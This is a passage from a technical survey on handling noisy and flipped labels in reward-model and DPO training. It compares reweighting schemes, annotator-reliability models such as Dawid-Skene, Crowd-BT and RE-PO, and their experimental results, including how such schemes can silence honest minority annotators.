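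Reward models rarely train for long enough to reach this state. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the influence of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* that weights can still help early in training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network did not begin to tell the two rare digits apart until about step 183, but with weights it was making balanced progress on all four by step 70.

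Later tests on language models also find that weights matter over a normal amount of fine-tuning. In *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026), removing the sample weights lowered CodeLlama-7B's average coding score from 52.3 to 48.0 in one setting and from 51.7 to 49.8 in another. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B learned mathematics much better with one weight per sequence than with one per token, which could not happen if weights had no effect. Neither test involved reward models or flipped labels. Weights may matter less in larger models, since *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work that found this pattern.

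### Growing margins and a moving threshold

Margins also grow during ordinary training, long before the fit is perfect, which is why RW-DPO measures them in robust scale units. The effect on a fixed threshold can be large. Suppose the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5, and a rule flags every label with a margin below −1. If training multiplies all the margins by the same factor, the rule flags more labels although no comparison has changed its order:

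| Margins multiplied by | Flagged by a fixed threshold of −1 | Flagged by a threshold of −0.67 robust scale units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% |
| 8 | 23% | 9% |

The fixed threshold would eventually flag all the labels that the model contradicts, 25% in this example.

Dividing the margins by their scale discards their size, but the size of the true margin determines how likely a contrary label is to be a flip. After rescaling, the lower tail of a dataset made up entirely of close calls would look just as suspicious as that of a dataset full of clear comparisons. The share of flagged labels is therefore a poor guide to how many are wrong. In Luo and colleagues' two-pass runs, the flagged share rose only from 12.8% to 17.9% as the share of flipped labels tripled from 10% to 30%.

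Using a common scale also assumes that all margins grow in proportion. Memorization breaks this assumption by moving contradicted labels from negative margins to positive ones, and rescaling cannot make those margins negative again.

### A loop that confirms its own errors

When a model's own predictions determine the label weights, reweighting can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 comparisons, and careless annotators have favoured the longer answer in 60 of them, although the shorter one is better. Ordinary training gives the longer answer a margin of 0.41. If a rule halves the weight of the 40 labels that contradict the model, the refitted margin is 1.10, and if it halves them again, 1.79. The model becomes more confident in the wrong answer without any new evidence, because the rule discounts the correct labels.

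This example is realistic because reward models have systematic biases. Verhoeven and colleagues found that, on comparisons they had not trained on, models tended to score long, compliant answers higher. They tended to get a comparison wrong when a person had preferred a brief answer or a refusal, and fitted those labels only by memorizing them. A residual-based rule would treat many of these honest labels as flips. Discounting them would strengthen the bias towards length and could teach the model to score refusals too low, which matters for safety.

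Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that reversing or softening bad labels improves a reward model if the developer can identify them accurately. The most useful remedies therefore address where the residuals come from.

### Early residuals or late ones?

During the first pass through the data, the model computes each comparison's residual before training on that comparison, so memorization cannot hide a flipped label. But the model's first few thousand judgments are close to guesses, so a developer has to wait for some training before using the residuals, as Luo and colleagues did.

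On the second pass the model is better trained, but it has already seen every label once. In the two-pass runs described earlier, Luo and colleagues found a flag precision (the share of flagged labels that were flips) of 24% to 50%, compared with 17% to 42% in one-pass runs. They attribute the improvement to sharper margins in the second pass. If memorization had already hidden many of the flips, precision would probably have fallen.

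The threshold also changed between the two sets of runs, which weakens the comparison. The one-pass runs flagged labels from 0.5 robust scale units of disagreement and the two-pass runs from 0.85. The stricter threshold should raise precision by itself because it flags only stronger contradictions. The second pass may also help, but these results do not establish by how much. They also come from LoRA training, where one earlier exposure may have little effect on the model, so they do not reduce the concern about a model like Cohere's that collapses on a second pass.

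A developer can avoid this trade-off by computing each comparison's residual with a fully trained model that was not trained on that comparison. The simplest way is to split the data in two, train a model on each part, and use it to compute residuals for the other. There is some evidence that such residuals are informative. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 disagreed with most of the labels that their reward models contradicted most strongly, and these labels came from validation comparisons that the models had not been trained on.

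The split has to keep related comparisons together. Verhoeven and colleagues keep each user's comparisons on the same side, since a model that has seen some of a person's choices may recognise the rest. With rankings, all comparisons from one prompt should also stay together, or the model will be tested on answers it saw in training. Held-out residuals remove the effect of memorisation, but they are still biased by the systematic preferences described above.

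### Two models that check each other

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to stop a model from confirming its own errors by having another model choose its training data. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side:

1. At the start of each pass, sort the comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest, so that training moves from easy cases to hard ones.
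2. In each batch, let each model select the comparisons with the largest margins. The share it keeps is one minus the estimated noise rate.
3. Train each model on the comparisons that the other selected.

Each comparison thus gets a weight of one or zero, depending on the other model's residual. The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B for two passes. For models trained on HH-RLHF, the table shows accuracy on that dataset's test set and on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

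| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF, standard | HH-RLHF, collaborative | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.05 | 72.39 | 66.53 | 77.63 |
| 20% | 66.47 | 70.43 | 65.78 | 76.19 |
| 40% | 59.99 | 61.12 | 64.42 | 74.36 |

The paper's headline gain is 9.94 points on RewardBench with 40% of labels flipped. The gain was larger, 11.1 points, with no labels flipped, so catching the added flips cannot be the main reason for the improvement. The method may also have removed errors already in HH-RLHF, and the easy-to-hard ordering may have helped. On HH-RLHF's own test set, the gain with 40% of labels flipped was only 1.1 points.

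The category scores also cast doubt on the headline gain of 9.94 points. At 40% flips, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.2% on reasoning and from 81.4% to 85.2% on ordinary chat, but fell from 44.1% to 34.9% on difficult chat and from 71.2% to 68.9% on safety. A plain average of the four categories improves by 1.5 points. No set of category weights reproduces both overall scores, and weights that reproduce the standard model's reported overall score of 64.42 allow a gain of at most 7.2 points. The cause may be a reporting error or an unusual way of computing the total, and until someone explains the discrepancy, 9.94 is best treated as an upper estimate.

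Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which each model selected its own training data. It did worse than the two-model version, which is the most direct evidence here that self-confirmation is harmful. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one improved both. Using two models is less likely to help with errors that they share. Two copies of Llama trained on the same labels will probably both favor long answers, so neither will correct the other's mistake.

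The method also needs an estimate of the noise rate, because it discards that share of every batch, whether or not the batch contains bad labels. The estimate can be rough, since keeping anywhere from 70% to 90% of each batch gave competitive results.

### A training schedule and its cost

A cautious schedule for a reward model would separate finding suspicious labels from training the final model:

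1. Split the comparisons into two halves, keeping each prompt, and where possible each annotator, on one side.
2. Train a reward model on each half for one pass with the ordinary loss.
3. Score each half with the model trained on the other, and divide the margins by their MAD.
4. Give full weight to every label above a negative threshold, and discount or discard those below it. Choose the threshold on a small set of carefully checked labels.
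5. Read about 200 of the flagged comparisons, looking especially for short answers and refusals that the annotator was right to prefer. With a sample of that size, the estimated share of real errors has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.
6. Start again from the pretrained model and train on all the comparisons for one pass, with the weights fixed.

The last step restarts training because a model that has memorized a flipped label will not forget it when the label's weight drops. It stops after one pass because with more passes the model memorizes more and the weights have less effect. If a developer needs more passes, discarding suspicious labels is safer than giving them small weights. Another option, described in *Command A*, is to train on doubtful data first and finish on the most trusted data. Cohere used about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by several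 reward models, in the first stage and about 350,000 high-quality ones in the second.

Scoring a comparison takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it. In units of one ordinary training pass, the costs are approximately:

| Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one pass | 1 |
| Reweighting during training, two passes (RW-DPO) | 2 |
| Two halves, then a final model | 2.3 |
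| Two models for two passes (Collaborative Reward Modeling) | up to 4 |
| Five parts instead of two halves, then a final model | 5.3 |

Splitting the data into five parts takes more compute than splitting it in half because each of the five models trains on 80% of the data, but the residuals come from better-trained models. With two halves, each repeat of steps 2 and 3 with the new weights, which makes the procedure a true loop, adds 1.3 passes. Luo and colleagues' two-pass run on 19,852 comparisons took 5.4 hours on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. At that speed, the schedule with two halves would take a little over 6 hours, compared with 2.7 for one ordinary pass. Nobody seems to have tested this exact combination of steps, so a developer should also train an unweighted model for comparison, which adds one more pass.

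## Can the weights tell a bad annotator from one who disagrees?

A single contrary label is weak evidence of an error, but many datasets also record who gave each label. If careless annotators produce most of the flipped labels, a developer can learn more by pooling each annotator's residuals than by examining any one label.

### How many labels expose a careless annotator?

An annotator's reliability, $\eta$, is the probability that their label reports the true preference rather than the opposite. Suppose one annotator has a reliability of 90% and another 60%, and the comparisons are so clear that every honest label favours the better answer. The second annotator is then four times as likely to choose the worse answer (40% against 10%) and two-thirds as likely to choose the better one (60% against 90%). These ratios multiply across labels, so a record with the worse answer chosen in 8 of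 20 comparisons is $4^8\times(2/3)^{12}\approx 505$ times as likely to come from the 60% annotator as from the 90% one. A single label choosing the worse answer is only 4 times as likely.

A simple rule is to call an annotator unreliable after five or more contrary labels in 20. It wrongly flags 4% of the 90% annotators and misses 5% of the 60% ones. Closer comparisons require more labels, because honest annotators also choose the worse answer on them. For error rates of about 5% in both directions, the approximate numbers are:

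| True margin | How often the 90% annotator picks the better answer | How often the 60% annotator does | Labels needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 60% | 20 |
| 4 | 89% | 60% | 20 |
| 2 | 80% | 58% | 40 |
| 1 | 68% | 55% | 130 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | 490 |

In MultiPref, 227 annotators gave about 180 labels each. That is enough at a margin of 1 but not at 0.5.

Knowing how reliable an annotator is also helps in judging individual labels. At a margin of 2, a contrary label from the 90% annotator has a 45% chance of being a flip, as calculated earlier, while one from the 60% annotator has an 83% chance.

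### Estimating people and answers together

These figures assume that the developer knows the true scores. Without them, the developer needs the right answers to judge the annotators, but has to know which annotators to trust to find those answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where observers may report the same fact differently and nobody has the true response. They used expectation-maximization (EM), which they called "slow but sure", to alternate between estimating the hidden answers and estimating the other unknowns, including each observer's error rates.

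Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to preference labels. Each annotator $j$ has a table of probabilities $C^{(j)}_{tk}$, the chance of giving label $k$ when the true preference is $t$. Both can be "first answer", "second answer" or "tie", so the table can represent someone who avoids committing as well as someone who makes mistakes. With $\pi_t$ for the overall frequency of each true preference and $y_{ij}$ for annotator $j$'s label on comparison $i$, the two steps are

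$$\gamma_{it}\propto \pi_t\prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},\qquad C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=k}\gamma_{it}}{\sum_i\gamma_{it}}.$$

The first gives the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that $t$ is the true preference on comparison $i$. The second counts each annotator's labels again, using those probabilities as fractional counts.

Suppose an annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A and two with 60% accuracy choose B, with no ties and both answers equally likely to be better beforehand. The probability of these votes is $0.9\times0.4\times0.4=0.144$ if A is better and $0.1\times0.6\times0.6=0.036$ if B is better, so A is the true preference with probability 80%, although B won the vote. In the next step, the first annotator is credited with 0.8 of a correct answer for this comparison, and each of the others with 0.2.

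Huang and colleagues then train with DPO on the inferred preferences, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. The weight is $\tfrac12[\tanh(s/\lambda)+1]$, where $s$ runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. It equals one half for an even split and stays below 1 for unanimity, so an evenly split comparison still gets more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

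Dawid and Skene's model has no term for how close a comparison is, so people who happen to get harder comparisons look less reliable, even if they make no slips. The "tie" category may absorb some close calls, but otherwise a hard comparison and a careless annotator look the same in the model's table of probabilities. Huang and colleagues say that estimating preferences and reliability jointly prevents this.

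### Crowd-BT: reliability inside the Bradley-Terry model

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, dealt with close comparisons by adding reliability to the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, the probability that annotator $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is

$$\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i),$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the items' scores. This is Copas's flip model with a separate flip rate for each person. As with the weights in RW-DPO, a value of 0.5 removes a person's influence on the scores and a value of 0 reverses all their labels, which suits someone who has misread the instructions as well as someone malicious. Because both items' scores are in the formula, disagreement on a close comparison costs an annotator little.

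The fitting alternates between the scores and the reliabilities, usually starting with $\eta_k=1$ for everyone. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who judged 400 pairs, with ten labels per pair, and measured how often the fitted scores put two items in the right order:

| Average reliability | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from full trust | Crowd-BT, starting from five checked pairs |
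|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 83% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When most labels are wrong, the first fit ranks the items backwards. The loop then downweights the honest annotators, which makes the ranking slightly worse than using no weights. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers was enough to prevent this. Five pairs give only a very rough estimate of an annotator's reliability, but the estimate only has to start the loop in the right direction.

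Gains on real data were smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 judgments, about 20 per person. At the best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of text pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for plain Bradley-Terry and 66.9% when the researchers first took a majority vote on each pair. About half of the annotators had an estimated reliability near 1, so the weights had little to correct.

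### Reweighting people instead of labels

The closest relative of IRLS among these methods comes from online reputation systems. de Kerchove and Van Dooren (2007), in *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System*, score objects such as films from ratings by many people:

1. Give every rater the same weight.
2. Score each object by the weighted average of its ratings.
3. For each rater $i$, compute $d_i$, the average squared distance between their ratings and the objects' scores.
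4. Set the rater's weight to $c-d_i$, where $c$ is a constant large enough to keep every weight at or above zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the scores stop changing.

Step 2 is a weighted least-squares fit and step 4 is a weight function, so this is IRLS. Each rater gets one weight, computed from all of that rater's residuals. A large $c$ makes the result close to the plain average, and a smaller $c$ penalises outlying raters more.

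De Kerchove and Van Dooren tested the method on 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. They added 237 raters who gave random scores, so that a fifth of all raters were fake, and measured how far the films' scores moved in total. The movement was 30% smaller than with plain averages. When the 237 newcomers instead gave every film the lowest score except for one favourite, it was 58% smaller. The weights barely separated real raters from fake ones after one pass and did so much better at convergence, so repeating the loop was worthwhile. de Kerchove D'Exaerde and Van Dooren (2010), in *Iterative Filtering in Reputation Systems*, later developed the approach into a general class of voting systems. (Raters who coordinate, or who earn trust before abusing it, are a harder problem than these.)

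When raters form two camps, the result depends on the weight function. Suppose 80 people rate every film 1 and 20 rate every film 0, so the plain average is 0.80. With weights of $2-d_i$, the loop settles at 0.86 wherever it starts. An earlier paper, *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, uses weights of $1/d_i$, which move the score from 0.80 to 0.98 in one pass and then to 1. If that loop starts below 0.20, it goes to 0 instead. De Kerchove and Van Dooren proved that their own loop has only one solution, but they noted that several solutions could be useful if they reflect "two opinion trends".

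### RE-PO: the same idea in a language model

Cao and colleagues brought annotator reliability into language-model training with RE-PO, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference. It uses the Crowd-BT formula, but the margin $m$ comes from the language model being trained. For each batch, RE-PO does three things. First it computes the probability that each label is correct:

$$w=\frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(m)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

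Then it updates the language model on both versions of the label, weighted by that probability, with the loss

$$-\bigl[w\log\sigma(m)+(1-w)\log\sigma(-m)\bigr].$$

Finally, it moves annotator $k$'s reliability $\eta_k$ towards $\bar w_k$, the average $w$ of their labels in the batch, by setting $\eta_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\eta_k+\alpha\bar w_k$. In the main experiments, every reliability started at 0.9 and $\alpha$ was 0.1.

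The pull of a label is $w-\sigma(m)$. Early in training, when $m$ is near zero, $w$ is close to 0.9 and the pull is about 0.4 instead of the usual 0.5, which mildly discounts every label. As the model becomes more confident, $w$ approaches 1 for labels that agree with it and 0 for labels that strongly contradict it.

Cao and colleagues also extend the method to losses other than DPO's. They replace $\sigma(m)$ with the logistic function of the loss on the reversed label minus the loss on the stated one. They tried this with IPO, SimPO and CPO. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, SimPO needs no reference model and adjusts for length, and CPO also rewards the model for making the preferred answer likely.

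They trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. A language model then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate, then the raw win rate, both in percent. Label smoothing, the simpler alternative, mixes a fixed share of the reversed label into every comparison.

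| Model and loss | Standard | Label smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 28.5 / 28.6 | 29.7 / 27.5 | 35.5 / 33.0 |
| Mistral, IPO | 30.8 / 28.0 | 29.7 / 28.7 | 32.9 / 30.5 |
| Mistral, SimPO | 28.3 / 29.7 | 26.5 / 27.1 | 30.4 / 32.9 |
| Mistral, CPO | 26.3 / 26.4 | 28.5 / 28.8 | 27.6 / 27.8 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.8 / 42.9 | 41.3 / 42.6 | 44.1 / 46.2 |
| Llama, IPO | 43.6 / 41.6 | 40.3 / 38.2 | 48.3 / 48.6 |
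| Llama, SimPO | 44.5 / 37.1 | 48.1 / 38.7 | 46.9 / 39.4 |
| Llama, CPO | 35.9 / 40.3 | 35.3 / 34.8 | 40.1 / 43.8 |

RE-PO beat standard training in every row, by an average of 3.4 points in length-adjusted win rate. It also beat two other robust versions of DPO, one of which has a redescending loss. The largest gain, 7.0 points for Mistral with DPO, depends on the settings. The adjusted win rate was 30.9 to 31.4 with other starting reliabilities and 30.1 to 33.4 with other values of $\alpha$, so these gains over the standard 28.5 were only 1.6 to 4.9 points. The main experiments used the settings that scored best on the same benchmark.

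These datasets do not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels as coming from one annotator. RE-PO then estimates a single reliability during training, which amounts to Copas's constant flip rate. The results are therefore evidence for discounting improbable labels, but not for giving annotators different weights.

In the test with real annotators, which used MultiPref, RE-PO raised DPO's adjusted win rate from 28.8 to 31.8 for Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 for Llama. The gains were similar with a second AI judge. But the test compared RE-PO only with plain DPO, and a version of RE-PO with one reliability estimate shared by all annotators might have done as well, since that version gained 7.0 and 3.3 points on the other data.

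In another experiment, Cao and colleagues added random flips to copies of UltraFeedback and trained a small model on them. RE-PO's estimates stayed close to the true reliability, as defined by GPT-4o's labels. With two simulated annotators, the clean one's estimate correctly stayed steady as the other became less reliable. But random flips are the easiest case. Memorization could also undermine the estimates, because a model that has fitted every label will assign each one a high $w$, and all the estimated reliabilities will drift towards 1.

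Some of the labels that RE-PO rated as probably wrong do look like mistakes. One prompt asked for a single number identifying the topic of a text. The "preferred" answer gave the right number and then invented more questions, some with wrong answers, while the rejected one gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was correct.

### What happens to an honest minority

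On MultiPref, RE-PO gave most annotators a reliability near 1 and gave a smaller group clearly lower values, whether the starting value was 0.80 or 0.99. Cao and colleagues describe the lower group as noisy, but someone with unusual tastes would also get a low score, because RE-PO measures how far people disagree with the model, and the model learns mostly from the majority.

Suppose 80 annotators prefer short answers and 20 prefer detailed ones. In half of the comparisons, a short answer competes with an equally accurate detailed one. In the other half, one answer is clearly more accurate and everyone chooses it. Nobody makes mistakes. Start from an ordinary fit, in which short answers win with probability 80%, set every reliability to 0.9, and refit fully on each pass of RE-PO's updates:

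| Pass | Weight on a minority label for a detailed answer | Estimated reliability of the minority | Model's probability that the short answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.90 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 99.6% |

By the fifth pass, the method treats a minority annotator's label for a detailed answer almost entirely as a label for the short one. Luo and colleagues describe a reliability weight below one half as correcting a label's direction, but these labels already reflect what the minority prefers.

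Ordinary training already ranks the short answer first, so the weights only remove the evidence that a fifth of people prefer the other one. The larger harm is to the minority's other labels. At a reliability of 0.5, those labels have no effect on any new type of comparison where the model still scores both answers equally, even if everyone would agree on the better one. This includes comparisons of accuracy, which these 20 people judged perfectly reliably.

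The outcome depends heavily on how often the groups disagree. If only 10% of comparisons set short answers against detailed ones, the same loop restores the minority's weight to 1 and leaves the preference at 80%, because the minority's good record on the other comparisons makes an honest split more plausible than a run of mistakes. In this example, the minority always recovers if the groups disagree on fewer than one-sixth of comparisons and always loses its influence if they disagree on more than a quarter. In between, the result depends on the starting reliabilities. Pooling by annotator can therefore protect people with a few unusual views, but it penalizes those whose tastes differ broadly.

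### How much disagreement is error?

No study cleanly divides the disagreement in preference data into error and taste. The best breakdown so far is in *Diverging Preferences*, where verbosity figured in more of the sampled disagreements than errors in the answers did. This suggests that differences in taste are at least as common as missed errors in the answers when annotators disagree, though the breakdown doesn't count annotators' own slips.

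Ghafouri and colleagues measured whether annotators agree with themselves, and found that removing the most inconsistent ones also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. But they point out that annotators can be self-consistent without sharing a standard. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so their disagreement calls for clearer instructions rather than a lower weight for either.

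A dataset with repeated questions would allow a rough split. Suppose people give the same answer twice 82% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of 10% per label, but two different people agree only 73% of the time. If a share $t$ of pairs of people truly prefer opposite answers, then $0.82(1-t)+0.18t=0.73$, so $t$ is 14%. Of the 27% disagreement, 18 points would remain even if everyone had the same taste. (Close calls also make people contradict themselves, so the "error" here includes honest indecision.)

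### The alternatives and their costs

One alternative is to make the reward model represent disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, predict two numbers for each answer, an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$. The probability of preferring the first answer is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training target is the share of annotators who chose each answer, so a 4-to-1 vote stays a 4-to-1 vote.

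Comparisons alone cannot determine the spread, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues fix this with two extra labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people say an answer clears the low one and 16% say it clears the high one, its average is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2, because people disagree more about that answer.

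They report better reward models and better results after reinforcement learning on four datasets with diverging preferences. The method needs extra labels, which they got from external reward models or AI judges. These labels are cheap, but they bring the preferences of those systems into the estimate. The spread also reflects carelessness as well as taste, since random clicking increases disagreement too.

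Another option is to train a separate reward function for each group. This keeps the minority's view intact, but for a group that supplies 20% of the labels, the standard errors are more than twice those from the full dataset. The developer must also know who belongs to which group and decide which function to use for each user.

A developer could instead lower an annotator's weight only when they contradict themselves, so that people who consistently hold a minority view keep their full weight. On clear comparisons, an annotator who is 90% reliable repeats their own choice 82% of the time, compared with 52% for one who is 60% reliable. Telling the two apart takes about 24 repeated comparisons per annotator, or 13% more labelling in a dataset the size of MultiPref. The repeats need to be far enough apart that people don't remember their choices, and the two responses should swap sides to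 catch anyone who always clicks on the left. The check would still miss an annotator who always picks the longer response, because their choices would be perfectly consistent.

A milder rule based on consensus has a similar effect. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), annotators gain weight when they agree with the weighted vote, up to a fixed maximum, and lose weight when they disagree. A person decides ties. Anyone who agrees more often than not tends to end up near the maximum, so people with a few unusual views keep their influence, but so does the 60% annotator.

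People can also review the labels that the weights flag. If the rule flags 13% of HH-RLHF's training labels, checking all of them (about 21,000) at three minutes each would take more than 1,000 hours. Reviewing annotators instead would take far less time. In MultiPref, checking 20 flagged labels from each of the 23 people with the lowest reliability would take 23 hours. Reviewers should judge whether a careful person could have made the choice, not whether they would have made it themselves, or the review will only add another majority opinion.

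The results of such checks can also go back into the loop. *$R^2$LR* (2026) estimates the reliability of an AI annotator for image editing. It fixes the true scores of some examples at human labels and uses EM to estimate the rest. As with Chen and colleagues' five checked pairs, the weights then no longer depend only on agreement with the crowd. For contested questions of taste, the checked set has to accept both answers, because a single "correct" label would make the minority look unreliable again.

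## How well has reweighting worked in experiments?

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model with classical IRLS under that name, so the evidence comes from related methods. R3M limits the influence of each label, RW-DPO recomputes weights from robustly scaled margins, and other methods discard, soften or reverse suspicious labels. In most of the experiments, researchers train a language model directly with a DPO-style loss. In most, they also flip some labels deliberately so that they know which ones are wrong.

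### R3M on simulated robots and human labels

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M in 2024 on three simulated robots, called HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. A program with access to the true reward chose between short clips of movement, and a small neural network learned the reward from those choices. The score is the robot's return (its total true reward) divided by the return of a robot trained on the true reward, so 1 is as good as having no noise at all. They simulated three kinds of noise:

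- "Stochastic" labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, with all margins divided by 1, 2 or 3.
- "Myopic" labels give too much weight to the end of each clip.
- "Irrational" labels are wrong on the comparisons with the largest reward gaps.

R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise type and noise level. The labels with stochastic noise are ordinary Bradley-Terry choices with smaller margins, and none are flipped. R3M still raised the Ant robot's score from 0.67 to 0.85 when the margins were halved, so part of its benefit must come from something other than discounting errors. This may be because the cap enlarges margins, as it did in the earlier calculations.

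The irrational labels are the most direct test of whether a method can find flipped labels. The table gives the score for ordinary training, then for R3M, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

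In this test, the clearest comparisons in every batch all have wrong labels. Such flips should be the easiest to find, but the model can discover them only by generalising from less clear comparisons. At a 25% error rate, both methods lose most of the return. Results vary a lot between seeds (R3M's 0.29 for Hopper has a standard deviation of 0.43). The researchers also chose settings by the return of the finished policy, which a developer without the true reward could not do.

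For language, Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B with R3M's version of DPO on human labels from HH-RLHF (dialogue) and TL;DR (summaries). The main test added no flips. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the same model before preference training. The paper reports the share of wins and a second score based on wins minus losses, from which the losses follow:

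| Method | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% / 11.2% | 57.7% / 9.0% |
| DPO on filtered data | 55.1% / 20.2% | 62.6% / 10.5% |
| R3M | 64.1% / 11.5% | 62.1% / 11.1% |

R3M's win rate was over 4 points higher than DPO's on both tasks, but its loss rate was also slightly higher. If a tie counts as half a win, R3M's lead shrinks to about 2 points in dialogue and 1 in summaries. The standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points if the two models' results are independent, so this test is weak evidence by itself.

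The filtering baseline is close to one round of IRLS with weights of zero or one. It trains a model with DPO, discards every comparison whose margin falls below a threshold, and trains again, which takes twice as much compute as R3M. It matched R3M on summaries but did worse than plain DPO on dialogue, so whether filtering helps can depend on the dataset.

R3M marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels as outliers. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the summarization data may contain more errors. But the share depends on the chosen $\lambda$ and on the size of the model's margins, because a label counts as an outlier whenever its margin is below $\log(1/\lambda-1)$. Claude 3 agreed less often with the marked labels than with the others, so the marks do contain some information. R3M still outperformed DPO when the researchers flipped a random share of the labels,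 and its lead was larger on summaries.

### RW-DPO when the true preferences are known

In the simulations described earlier, Luo and colleagues also compared RW-DPO with other methods. The table shows the results when only comparisons with a true margin above 3.5 contain flips. The last column gives the angle between the estimated and the true direction of preference.

| Method | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Error in direction |
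|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 8.6° |
| Shifts with an L1 penalty, as in R3M | 99% | 35% | 6.9° |
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 6.4° |
| Discarding a fixed share of labels | 94% | 0.4% | 5.4° |
| Constant flip rate (Copas) | – | – | 5.3° |
| RW-DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 5.3° |
| Training on the true labels | – | – | 4.5° |

RW-DPO's flags are very accurate here, but Copas's likelihood, which flags nothing, recovers the direction equally well. A redescending influence, which shrinks toward zero for labels that strongly contradict the model, seems to be enough for a good fit. A list of suspicious labels is separately useful to someone who wants to repair the data.

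With random flips, no method improved the direction much. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the error was 21.9° for ordinary training, 21.7° for RW-DPO and 21.4° for Copas. The relative error in the coefficients, which also depends on their size, fell from 0.63 to 0.38 with RW-DPO, so nearly all the benefit came from correcting the scale of the scores. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which random flips shrink margins without reversing them. Correcting the scale makes the probabilities more accurate but hardly changes which answer ranks first.

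Every method in these simulations was tuned on a validation set with unflipped labels. Without one, choosing a cut is risky. When 10% of labels were flipped at random, a fixed cut of 0.85, which Luo and colleagues later used on a language model, gave a relative error of 0.41, against 0.36 for ordinary training, although it did better than ordinary training at higher flip rates.

### Correcting for an overall flip rate

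Experiments usually compare reweighting with two simpler methods, which treat every label as having the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped rather than singling out suspicious ones. Conservative DPO (cDPO; Eric Mitchell, 2023) applies the label smoothing described earlier at rate $\varepsilon$. Robust DPO (rDPO; Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead subtracts the reversed label's loss and rescales, so that the effect of random flips cancels out on average.

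Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare the pull of a label under the two methods:

$$\text{cDPO: } 1-\sigma(m)-\varepsilon,\qquad \text{rDPO: } 1-\sigma(m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

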